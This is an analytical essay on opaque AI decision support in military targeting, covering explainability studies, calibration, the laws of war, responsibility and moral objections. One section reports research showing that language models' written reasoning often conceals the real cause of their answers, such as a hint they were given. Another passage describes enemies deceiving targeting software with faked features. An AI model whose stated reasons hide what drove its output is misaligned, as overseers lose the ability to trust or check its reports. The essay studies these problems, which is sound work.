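Even an officer with plenty of time may be unable to find out why a system recommended a target. Suppose software labels a farmhouse an enemy command post, with 90% confidence, and recommends attacking it. The officer needs to know whether the label is true, which is a different question from why the software chose it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of a recognition system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone who watches the video can see that the person has no weapon and overrule the system without knowing what went wrong inside it. Opacity matters most when there is no such video, which is often the case when software infers a person's allegiance or what is happening indoors.

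### Complexity, secrecy and chains of tools

Some software is too complex for anyone to understand. A large neural network contains millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which change during training. An engineer could print them all and still not know why the farmhouse scored 90%. Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity "in practice", where people lack the skill or time to understand a system, from opacity "in principle", where not even its developers could understand it. They think nearly all systems trained on large datasets have both. Frequent retraining adds to the problem, because a new version may arrive before anyone has finished studying the old one.

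The officer can still test how the inputs affect the score. If staff remove the radio intercepts and the score drops to 40%, the intercepts mattered. But the officer cannot get a complete account of how the software combined them with the other inputs.

Secrecy can keep an officer from learning what other people know about a system. The supplier's engineers may know that their training data included few farmhouses from this region, but a contract or security classification may stop them from telling the officer. In *The Double Black Box*, published by Just Security, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks uses the title phrase to describe unreadable software inside a government that already makes decisions in secret. A Lawfare review of Deeks's book adds that government lawyers will struggle to trace training data, especially when private contractors train the systems.

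The supplier may know just as little about how the armed forces use its product. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. The people who know how a model was trained are therefore not the people who can see the target. A reviewer with access to both kinds of information could reduce this problem, but that access would not make the model's weights readable.

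A chain of tools can be opaque even if each tool is simple. Suppose one program finds an antenna on a building's roof, a second attributes a radio signal to the building, and a third infers from both that the building is a command post. If each step is right 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and all three steps must be right, the recommendation will be right about 73% of the time (0.9³). Each supplier could truthfully quote 90% for its own program, but perhaps nobody has calculated the figure for the whole chain.

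Real chains can be much longer. The US Army's new command platform, NGC2, combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes an internal Army memo on an early version: "we cannot see what users are doing". That version kept no log of users' actions and hosted applications that the Army had not assessed for security. Anduril, the main contractor, called the memo outdated, and Palantir said its own platform had no known vulnerabilities.

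By August 2026 the Army was putting every application through code scans and technical reviews before use. These checks mainly protect against hacking. To find out which application had introduced a mistake about the farmhouse, an officer would also need a record of what information each application passed to the next and how uncertain that information was.

### The main kinds of explanation

Developers try to reduce opacity by adding explanations to the output. For example, software can highlight the influential parts of a picture by covering one patch at a time and measuring how far the score falls. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes the main types of explanation used in decision support. The table applies them to the farmhouse and adds the written reasons that language models produce.

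| Kind of explanation | What the officer might see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image region | A coloured patch over the antenna | Whether the antenna is military |
| Influential features | Radio traffic and night-time visits raised the score most | Whether the visitors were soldiers or farm workers |
| Similar past cases | Three confirmed command posts that looked alike | How many ordinary farms also looked like this |
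| Counterfactual (a change that would alter the result) | Without the radio traffic, the label would be "farm" | Whether the signal came from this building |
| Written reasons | A paragraph about the antenna, the radio and the visitors | Whether those reasons produced the label |

The officer can learn something about the software from each explanation, and some explanations also help the officer decide what to check next. None of them adds evidence about the farmhouse, because the software has only rearranged information it already had.

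### Do explanations improve decisions?

Haag combined results from 27 articles and found that people given AI advice with explanations performed better on average than people with no help, but only slightly better than people given advice without explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice. The comparison with unexplained advice covered 7,706 participants, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains from explanations, so the true benefit may be smaller.

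Written reasons can increase people's reliance on a model without improving their accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study led from the US Army's research laboratory, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three quarters also saw its reasons, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. The reasons improved neither people's accuracy nor the match between their confidence and their accuracy. Neutral reasons made people follow the model significantly more often, while extremely persuasive ones mainly slowed them down. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

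The participants were online volunteers making low-stakes guesses, and the model was GPT-4o, which is now old. But other studies have found the same gap between confidence and performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. Specialists can react similarly. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), sleep-medicine practitioners rated their trust in unexplained software at 7.3, in their own manual scoring at 8.4 and in explained software at 8.8. One of them performed poorly but described the explanations as helpful.

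A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a flawed system when it came with a misleading explanation. In a stock-market experiment cited in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people followed a confident but wrong AI more often when its advice was explained with similar past cases than with features or rules. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* found that explanations also led people to attribute more responsibility to the AI, which would be unwelcome in a commander.

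Some studies have also found that explanations help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which people accepted correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable loss in their ability to override wrong advice. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that highlighted images helped factory inspectors and radiologists. Their tasks are probably the closest civilian parallels to checking a drone picture, because the highlighting directs people to something they can examine themselves.

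Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no benefit. Only ten studies gave any feedback and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies may have caused the difference.

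If Berger and colleagues are right, targeting is a difficult setting for explanations, because an officer who approves a strike on a farmhouse may never learn who was inside. Staff could instead practise on old cases with known answers, and learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes before they have to rely on explanations in real decisions.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

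Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. This text can leave out what actually determined the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that used a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. Models trained to reason at length give their real reasons more often than other models do, but they still often fail to.

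A headquarters' request for targeting advice might include a hint, such as a line saying that the colonel suspects a particular farmhouse. That opinion could decide the answer, as a commander's favourite plan can, even if the written reasons mention only an antenna and radio traffic. Those reasons could all be true, so checking the facts would not expose the opinion's influence.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes asking for the answer without reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, or replacing it with meaningless text. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer, but that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to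 solve the problem. A worked calculation of fuel and range therefore deserves more trust as an explanation than a paragraph defending a label. Even so, *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that reasoning can appear faithful while omitting key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that staff can adapt, in which the tester changes the factors listed as decisive in the model's explanation. If the explanation lists radio traffic as decisive, staff can remove the radio reports and query the model again several times, because its answers vary between runs. If the label never changes, radio traffic was probably not decisive, although the remaining evidence may have been enough on its own. Staff should also test removing information that the explanation left out, starting with the colonel's opinion.

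### What "90% sure" should mean

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose a system gives 90% confidence to each of 200 items. An officer who trusts that figure would expect about 20 errors. If there are 50, the system's accuracy is only 75%, and it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since a sample of this size puts the true accuracy between roughly 69% and 81%.

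Engineers could make the screen show 75% instead of 90%, but staff need separate figures for each setting because an average can hide large differences. Suppose 100 of the items were in open country, where the system was right on 95, and 100 were in towns, where it was right on 55. The corrected figure would be 20 points too low in open country and 20 points too high in towns, where a mistake is likely to endanger more civilians.

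A program can also be well calibrated but useless. In the earlier example of a territory where 3% of the people were fighters, a program that gave every resident a 3% chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone tell who was a fighter and who wasn't.

It is unclear how well people use these figures. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which 72 participants' trust rose and fell with the displayed confidence, but their decisions did not improve. Earlier work by Marusich and others found that showing uncertainty information with the prediction led to better decisions than showing the prediction alone.

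The confidence figure can also become wrong when conditions change. In 2021 the US Air Force took an experimental program trained to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle and tested it on near-vertical views of several missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was right about 25% of the time while giving a confidence of 90%.

### Where a good track record is enough

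Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. The same argument applies to software. If independent checks found that a program had correctly classified 950 of 1,000 buildings in this region last month, that record would be a better reason to trust it than any explanation it could write. The record has to come from the same version of the software, using similar sensors in similar conditions, and someone must have established the correct classifications.

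The most obvious reason a record can mislead is that conditions have changed, as the Air Force test shows. An explanation can help staff judge how far the record still applies. If the highlighted region covers tracks in the snow and not the launcher, they know that a good winter record may be worthless in spring. For this purpose, the explanation does not have to persuade anyone about a particular target.

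Rare cases are harder to test because they barely affect overall accuracy. If five of the 1,000 buildings are clinics, the software can mistake all five for military sites and still be right 99.5% of the time. Even a perfect score on five clinics would prove little, since a system that misclassified 45% of clinics would get five in a row right about one time in twenty. Testers would have to deliberately collect many more examples of clinics before anyone used the system.

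An enemy can also deliberately cause the software to fail. In an article carried by Air Force Times, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. The ICRC warns that attacks on machine learning models can cause errors that operators often cannot detect. An enemy who discovers that antennas raise a building's score as a target can put an antenna on a farmhouse that is empty or has a family inside. The software's past accuracy is little help in predicting such deception, because the enemy chooses when to start. An enemy who captured the software's explanations could also learn what to fake.

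One response is to use opaque software only where people already know roughly what a sensible answer looks like. Cropsey, an Air Force official working on the service's battle network, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can second-guess a system with a narrow task. This limit is sound, but it excludes many of the problems commanders most want help with, such as finding a pattern in more data than any staff could read.

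### The argument from practical judgement

Wood and Rebera argue that when a system is opaque, more depends on the character and practical judgement of the people who use it. Technical explanations and rules help, but someone still has to recognise when a rule doesn't fit. For example, a system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that the soldier is bathing, which would make a person hesitate. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what matters in a situation without working it out from a formula.

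They add that judgement is a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. They recommend that commanders avoid opaque systems by default, and consider one only if they have looked for help from subordinates and more predictable software and still expect to run out of sound judgement. In their example, a commander can handle the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. The commander might then let software analyse surveillance reports or launch interceptors against incoming missiles, and keep making the other decisions. Superiors should withhold such systems from officers who can't recognise their own limits.

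This is a useful response to the idea that a better screen will solve the problem, and it gives commanders a reason to decide in advance what they will delegate. But part of the supporting argument is weak. Wood and Rebera say that if human sensitivity could be reduced to rules, programmers would probably have coded it already. Machine learning is largely meant for patterns that nobody can write down as rules, so the lack of a rule does not show that software cannot learn the pattern. The stronger point is that a targeting system can respond only to what is in its data, and nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

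The proposal also relies on commanders to assess how much capacity for judgement they have left, and a commander who has been awake for thirty hours would make that assessment with impaired judgement. Wood and Rebera rely on superiors to step in, but the superiors may be just as tired. To guard against delegating too readily and losing skills, Wood and Rebera also suggest that someone who has delegated properly should end the day with almost no capacity left, which would leave little for a surprise attack at midnight. A fixed limit on hours or on the number of approvals would be cruder, but an exhausted officer could apply it without having to assess their own judgement.

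Wood and Rebera also compare working with an opaque system to handling an animal or getting to know a colleague. Operators learn the signs that the system is near its limits. This could work where a crew uses one stable system and sees the results, but it is less convincing when a supplier changes the model every few weeks, or when the crew moves to other jobs just as it has learned how the system behaves.

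### Human analysts are opaque too

Commanders already act on advice that nobody can fully explain. An experienced analyst may say that a farmhouse "looks wrong" and be right without knowing why. Asking for reasons doesn't always help. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson concluded in 1977 that people often give plausible but mistaken reasons for their own choices. Wood and Rebera themselves defend expert intuition that no one can put fully into words, so on their account a commander judges opaque advice with an intuition that is also opaque.

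A blanket rule against using anything that can't explain itself fails because it would also exclude good analysts who can't explain their judgments. Software is also easier to test, because engineers can run it a thousand times with one detail changed, while an analyst who has already seen a farmhouse will be influenced by that first look.

But the comparison doesn't show that the two deserve equal trust. A commander can ask an analyst what else the building might be, send the analyst to look for new evidence, and hold the analyst responsible for carelessness. A language model can answer the same question fluently, but its answer may have no connection with how it reached its original conclusion. Commanders also know from a lifetime's experience that frightened or tired people make mistakes. That experience is less help in judging a program, because a small change in camera angle that wouldn't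 trouble a person can ruin the program's results.

A shared model can also lead every headquarters to make the same mistake, such as taking farm antennas for military ones, and their agreement will look like confirmation. An analyst who makes that mistake alone will spoil only their own files, and a colleague may notice.

Commanders also need a reason to trust human intuition. According to research that Berger and colleagues cite, intuition develops well when people get quick and accurate feedback, and badly when feedback is late, noisy or missing. An analyst who has spent years labelling vehicles and learning whether the labels were right may have excellent instincts about vehicles. But if the same analyst has had almost no feedback on suspected command posts, a feeling about the farmhouse is as untested as the software's 90% figure.

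## Legal duties and moral responsibility

A commander who relies on an analyst's instinct or a program's score keeps the same legal duties. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. SIPRI finds broad agreement that the law lets these people use machines to inform the judgements the rules require, but limits that reliance. States disagree about where the limits lie, and they probably differ from one duty to another.

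### Distinction and precautions

Image recognition can help an officer tell a rocket launcher from a timber lorry, but identifying an object is not enough to make it a lawful target. The object must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A person's legal position can change within seconds. The law protects a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, even though the fighter's phone records and past contacts have not changed. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that many states acknowledge how hard it is to train software to recognise surrender, wounds or a civilian who has stopped taking part in the fighting. Someone therefore has to judge whether the facts behind a recommendation are still true.

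It is also unclear how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. In *The 'Need' for Speed*, Bo and Dorsey (2024) object that an army using a system with 90% accuracy knows in advance that one target in ten will be unlawful. The law sets no percentage, but it does require feasible checks. Suppose a list of 100 names includes 10 civilians, and checking each name for half an hour would find 8 of them, leaving 2 civilians among 92 names. An army that has the fifty hours this takes but skips the checks has neglected a feasible precaution, even if 90% certainty would otherwise have been enough.

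Software is probably most useful for taking precautions. It can look up a building in several databases, compare weapons and angles of attack, and monitor a street for an approaching bus. The ICRC reports the argument that faster and wider analysis could help forces comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians. This argument can imply a duty to use the software, since a commander who has a reliable tool for finding clinics but does not use it may have failed to take a feasible precaution.

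A person must still decide when to stop checking. Another day of surveillance might reveal a family in the building, or it might give a launcher time to fire on a town. The law also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation, so a force can't treat precautions as a single check before each strike. Bo and Dorsey argue that rapid decisions can outpace precautions with or without AI. They quote an Israeli official who said there was "no time to delve deep into the target".

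### Forecasting deaths and judging whether they are excessive

Planners can calculate a simple collateral damage estimate by multiplying the number of people likely to be in each place by the chance that the weapon will kill each of them, then adding the results. In the ammunition warehouse example, 100 people live in the flats across the road. By day, 30 of them are at home and 20 railway workers are near the siding. At night, 80 residents are at home and the workers have left. A large bomb has a 5% chance of killing each resident at home and a 20% chance of killing each worker. A small bomb has a 2% chance of killing each resident at home, but that rises to 30% if the shells in the warehouse explode.

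| Strike | Residents at home | Workers nearby | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb, day | 30 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Large bomb, night | 80 | 0 | 4 |
| Small bomb, night | 80 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Small bomb, night, shells explode | 80 | 0 | 24 |

Such estimates are useful because they let planners compare options. In the first three rows, attacking at night with the small bomb would kill about four fewer people than attacking by day with the large one. But estimating tools often leave out secondary explosions, which are a danger when the target is full of shells. If there is an even chance of a secondary explosion, the average is 12.8 deaths, although the likely result is either one or two deaths or about two dozen. The tools may also omit slower harm, such as patients dying because the clinic has lost its electricity.

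Even a perfect forecast of the deaths from a strike would not settle whether they are excessive, because that also depends on the military advantage. A strike on a warehouse may be forecast to kill four people whether the warehouse supplies a whole front or holds a dozen crates of shells, and shells and lives have no common unit of comparison. The advantage also depends on the commander's plans, including whether an offensive is about to begin, and on whether the enemy guns have another source of shells.

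Under the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties, commanders have a fairly broad margin of judgement and should use common sense and act in good faith. Two honest commanders could therefore reach different decisions from the same estimate. Investigators can later compare the forecast with the number of dead, but they can't determine from the death toll alone whether the attack was disproportionate, because the legal test is what the commander could reasonably have expected beforehand.

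American forces used to set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needed a superior's approval. The value determined who could approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. With a cut-off of ten, a strike expected to kill nine civilians would still be unlawful if the target were a dozen crates, while one expected to kill twelve might be lawful if it stopped missiles from hitting a city. Critics argue that anchoring, the tendency for a figure seen early to influence later judgements, leads officers to treat the number as an allowance. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018. The dispute over Israel's reported ceilings is partly about whether officers treated them as allowances.

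According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments*, the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock concludes that AI is unfit to assess proportionality because someone has to weigh human lives against military gain. This argument is persuasive for the final judgement, because a designer could automate it only by fixing in advance how much military gain justifies the loss of a life, as the number k does in the ranking of strike options.

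Software might still help commanders to be consistent, for example by showing a commander that last week they refused a similar strike with fewer expected deaths. The commander would then have to explain the difference or reconsider. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that using AI makes the law of targeting more mechanical and objective. However, consistency improves decisions only if the earlier ones were sound, and a program that compares new strikes with old ones could lead commanders to repeat bad decisions.

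### Dorsey and Bo's analysis and the case for better information

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that AI is increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. They challenge the assumption that advisory software leaves human judgement intact, which has led much of the legal debate to concentrate on autonomous weapons. They trace the duty of precautions through the targeting cycle and use Israel's reported practice since October 2023 as a case study. They are most concerned about the combination of speed, system error and cognitive bias.

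Suppose software nominates a man at his house as a target, and an analyst with a long queue confirms only that he is male. A planner treats the identification as settled and chooses a bomb. The commander receives an estimate of four civilian deaths and carefully considers whether that would be excessive. But if the man is not a fighter, killing him offers no military advantage to weigh against those deaths.

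Large numbers of targets make this more likely. In their earlier article, Bo and Dorsey cite a report that the Israeli army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while Gospel could produce 100 a day. They suggest that having more targets leads to more strikes, partly because of action bias, the tendency to act even when waiting would be better.

The case study relies on reported practice, and the army disputes much of what its officers have told journalists. It is therefore better evidence of how legal checks can fail than of how often they did. An article in the legal journal Justice argues, as the army does, that fuller checks follow the AI step, and adds that legal advisers review the facts as well as the law. That review would prevent the error in the example only if the advisers used independent evidence.

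Another, more general argument for AI advice is that it could give commanders better information. Voss explains in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that commanders depend on intelligence to decide whether something is a military objective, whether an attack is proportionate and which precautions would work. Better information could improve all three decisions. Bad information led to the strikes on the embassy in Belgrade and the school in Minab, and software that had shown planners the analyst's note from 2019 might have saved the children. Nadibaidze and colleagues also accept that the systems could bring humanitarian benefits, depending on how people use them.

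Dorsey and Bo's argument is compatible with this. A system can encourage commanders to attack so many targets that they make more mistakes overall, even if it gives them better information about each one. Armed forces could help settle which effect is larger by publishing how often a system's output led staff to cancel, delay or change a strike, and how many strikes it helped them carry out.

Other critics are more sceptical of human approval. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that some designs reduce approval to a "nominal input" without legal or moral reflection, and that governments turn to decision support to make controversial weapons look legitimate. The first claim fits what is known about hurried reviews. The claim about motive is harder to show, because armed forces also have ordinary reasons to want faster analysis. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini's *Warfare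 at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* proposes extending "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons, to systems that only advise.

### Who can be held responsible

Suppose an officer approves a strike on the farmhouse that software labelled a command post, and the bomb kills a family. Prosecutors could easily identify the officer but would struggle to get a conviction. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker meant to attack civilians. For a disproportionate attack, the prosecution must prove that the attacker knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. If the officer honestly believed the label, the intended targets were soldiers, and carelessness in trusting the label is not enough for a conviction.

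Some courts have applied a lower standard. In the Galić case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking recklessly, which means consciously taking the risk that the targets are civilians. This is why the UN mission's finding of "more than mere negligence" at Minab matters legally. Even under that standard, a prosecutor would need to prove what a particular officer knew about the risk. The officer could cite the software's 90% confidence as evidence of good faith, even if its recommendation was flawed.

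A commander can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes that the commander knew, or should have known, subordinates were committing. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but this kind of responsibility normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the officer who approved the strike lacked the necessary intent, there may be no crime for which the commander can be held responsible. The software can't count as the subordinate, because a program can't commit a crime.

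Prosecutors might have a better case against a commander who ordered staff to rely on the system. Suppose its nominations are right 90% of the time and the errors are independent. An officer approving one strike can reasonably think the target is probably lawful. But a commander who orders 50 strikes based only on the system's nominations should expect about five to be aimed at the wrong people, and the chance of at least one error is 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

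A prosecutor could argue that this commander knew attacks on civilians would follow in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that every army expects some mistakes, and that knowing an error rate isn't the same as knowing that a particular person is a civilian. No court appears to have decided this question. Bo reported in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving AI targeting.

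A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and it owes reparation for them. A claim against the state therefore avoids some of the difficulty of proving a person's intent, but victims often depend on their own government to pursue it. The state accused may still argue that a reasonable mistake was not a violation, or pay without admitting one. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on Flight 655, but it did not accept legal liability.

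The developer is further from the strike, and a prosecutor would have to connect the developer's work to a particular crime and show that the developer could have foreseen it. Bo thinks opacity may sometimes make the causal link impossible to establish. Civil claims may be no easier for victims. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of Flight 655's passengers against the government and companies involved in building Aegis, because American law bars claims arising from combat. A supplier who knowingly hid a defect would still bear serious moral responsibility, as would an official who knew of the defect and approved the system anyway.

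Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which investigators kept focusing on the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The nearest officer could be blamed in the same way. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik calls mistakes "forced errors" when conditions elsewhere in the system made them inevitable. An officer with 86 seconds to review each target might make such an error, and the commander who set the pace would then deserve more of the blame.

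### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow and others argue that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, in which a machine does something unlawful and unexpected but nobody can fairly be held responsible. Decision support may seem to avoid this problem because a person approves the attack. Deane Baker and Kevin Jon Heller doubt that even autonomous weapons pose a special problem of responsibility, since in their view such weapons carry out human decisions. By the same reasoning, a commander who chooses to rely on software remains responsible for the result.

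This reply works well when the commander had a real choice. A commander who uses software in a region where nobody has tested it takes a risk and should answer for it. The reply is less convincing if headquarters ordered every unit to use the system, the supplier kept its error rates secret, and staff cuts left nobody to check the results. Most of the responsibility then belongs to the people who created those conditions.

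A system may also fail in a way nobody could have foreseen, even though everyone tested and used it carefully. Punishing someone would then be unfair, but the commander should still have to explain the strike, and the state should compensate the family and stop using the system until engineers understand the failure. The reply to Sparrow therefore shows that somebody can owe an explanation and a remedy without being guilty, but not that somebody will always deserve punishment.

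Heller also argues that soldiers already make innocent mistakes, such as attacking a vehicle they wrongly believe is an enemy tank, so the responsibility gap would matter only if machines made it larger. Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, because it results partly from laws that focus on intended harm and from a lack of political will to address other harm. There are also no good statistics on human targeting errors for comparison.

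Heller's test is still reasonable, but decision support could well fail it. Decision support adds data labellers, programmers and testers to a process in which people already easily blame one another. Bo cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe analysts blaming commanders for unrealistic demands while commanders blame the intelligence. At Minab, several people failed to correct or check the same record, and possibly none of them intended to harm a civilian. Investigators looking for one person with a guilty mind may find nobody, even when the organisation was plainly at fault.

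Bo expects prosecutors to pay more attention to foreseeable risks and failures of supervision. This would reduce the gap, but it could also place the blame on the most junior supervisor. To avoid that, courts would need to ask who controlled the error threshold, the training and the time available for each review.

### Moral objections that would survive perfect accuracy

If a decision support system made no errors, everyone on its target list would be a fighter and every casualty forecast would be correct. Objections about mistaken identity would no longer apply, but some moral objections would remain. Most of the remaining objections come from work on autonomous weapons, so they need some adjustment when a person still approves each strike.

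In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz object to "intensified systematization", in which calculation, classification and optimisation come to dominate killing. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified conditions that weaken moral restraint. People feel less responsible when an authority has approved the violence. Routine shifts their attention from the meaning of the task to its details. They also find killing easier when they no longer see the victims as fully human.

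Renic and Schwarz find these conditions in colonial wars, Nazi Germany, the American use of "body counts" in Vietnam and the American drone programme, though they do not claim these are morally equivalent. Barack Obama said of the drone programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". In *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023), Renic and Schwarz extend their criticism to AI targeting in Gaza.

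Defenders reply that soldiers also commit atrocities out of rage, fear or hatred, which a machine does not feel. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller argues that fighting with machines will eventually be more humane than fighting with human soldiers. Another response, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), credits Heller with describing soldiers as they are, including their moral flaws. Renic and Schwarz answer that cold, orderly violence has also caused some of history's worst atrocities.

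Their examples are weaker arguments against a perfectly accurate system, because much of the wrong in those cases lay in killing people who were not legitimate targets, which perfect accuracy would exclude. Systems can also restrain violence, as no-strike lists and legal reviews do. Even so, killing could become so easy that leaders stop asking whether the next lawful strike is necessary. Decision support carries the same danger, especially if commanders measure success by the number of targets.

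Moral distance is a related concern. Renic and Schwarz quote the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who played a minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared that technology lets people contribute to acts whose effects they can't imagine and would not approve of if they could. An officer who sees a name, a score and a button may also struggle to imagine the effects of pressing it.

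Distance in war is much older than AI, and it can help people act well. An officer who is not under fire may have more time to notice a child than a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. A drone crew can watch a house for hours, while an artillery crew may never see its target. Decision support increases moral distance mainly when officers read a summary instead of seeing the scene, so commanders could reduce that distance by requiring them to look at the scene and read who else lives there. This would make the consequences harder to ignore, but it would not guarantee that officers care about them.

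In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu is concerned about "moral deskilling". Soldiers acquire military virtues through repeated practice, so a force that hands its difficult decisions to machines may gradually lose those virtues. The harm would be a lasting decline in military ethics, beyond any single violation of the law. An officer using decision support might spend years approving ranked lists without ever having to work out which strikes are worth the harm they cause.

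Practice can make judgement worse as well as better, since an officer can become used to excusing civilian deaths. Training with difficult cases could preserve some skill, particularly if officers have to defend their reasons before they see the software's ranking, but it can't fully reproduce the experience of making a real decision about someone's life. Güneysu's argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about a slow change. An armed force could test it by giving officers the same cases before and after several years of using the software, and comparing them with officers who worked without it.

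Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz cite, welcome part of this change. They argue that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers the burden of killing and the moral injury it can cause, which is the lasting distress of having acted against one's conscience. This would benefit soldiers, but distress can also be a sign that someone understands what killing involves, and an army that removed it completely might lose a reason for restraint.

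The dignity objection concerns the person being targeted. Christof Heyns, a former UN human rights investigator, argued that people facing an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity because their opponent is a machine. Renic and Schwarz add that such a system turns a person into a pattern of data and cannot properly assess the person's moral worth. They think the wrong lies in how the system selects the target, so it would remain even if a human-operated weapon caused the same injuries.

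One reply is that people killed by ordinary weapons, such as distant artillery, rarely have a chance to plead with their attackers either. The law also allows forces to attack enemy soldiers because of their status, without judging each one's character or conduct. If dignity required an individual moral assessment before every killing, it would rule out much of what the law now permits in war. Some people would accept that conclusion, but their objection would then apply to much of warfare, not specifically to AI.

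A narrower version of the objection is more convincing for decision support. A soldier's uniform makes their status visible, but someone whom software identifies from contacts and movements may not know which facts count against them or have any way to answer them. Even if the software is always right, an officer who looks only at the score treats the person as an entry in a database. The officer could avoid this by examining what the person has done and whether killing them is necessary, but has little time to do so when approving hundreds of accurate recommendations in a night.

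## Measuring civilian harm after strikes

Some moral objections to AI targeting advice would apply even if the advice were perfectly accurate, but many people would set them aside if it saved civilian lives. Testing whether it does requires counting civilian deaths after strikes. Supporters have good reasons to expect fewer deaths, but a study of American strikes in Somalia, published in November 2026, found no sign of a reduction. The study also could not show that AI had increased deaths.

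### The humanitarian case

Armed forces often kill civilians because they misunderstand what they are looking at, and software might help with that. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) argue this in detail in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. They work for CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

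In about half the incidents in which American forces killed civilians in Afghanistan, they had mistaken the civilians for fighters and targeted them. The forces had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a genuine target. More precise bombs do not prevent deaths from mistaken identity. The New York Times found such a case in the Pentagon's files. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which was actually a child, into an Islamic State position and struck the building.

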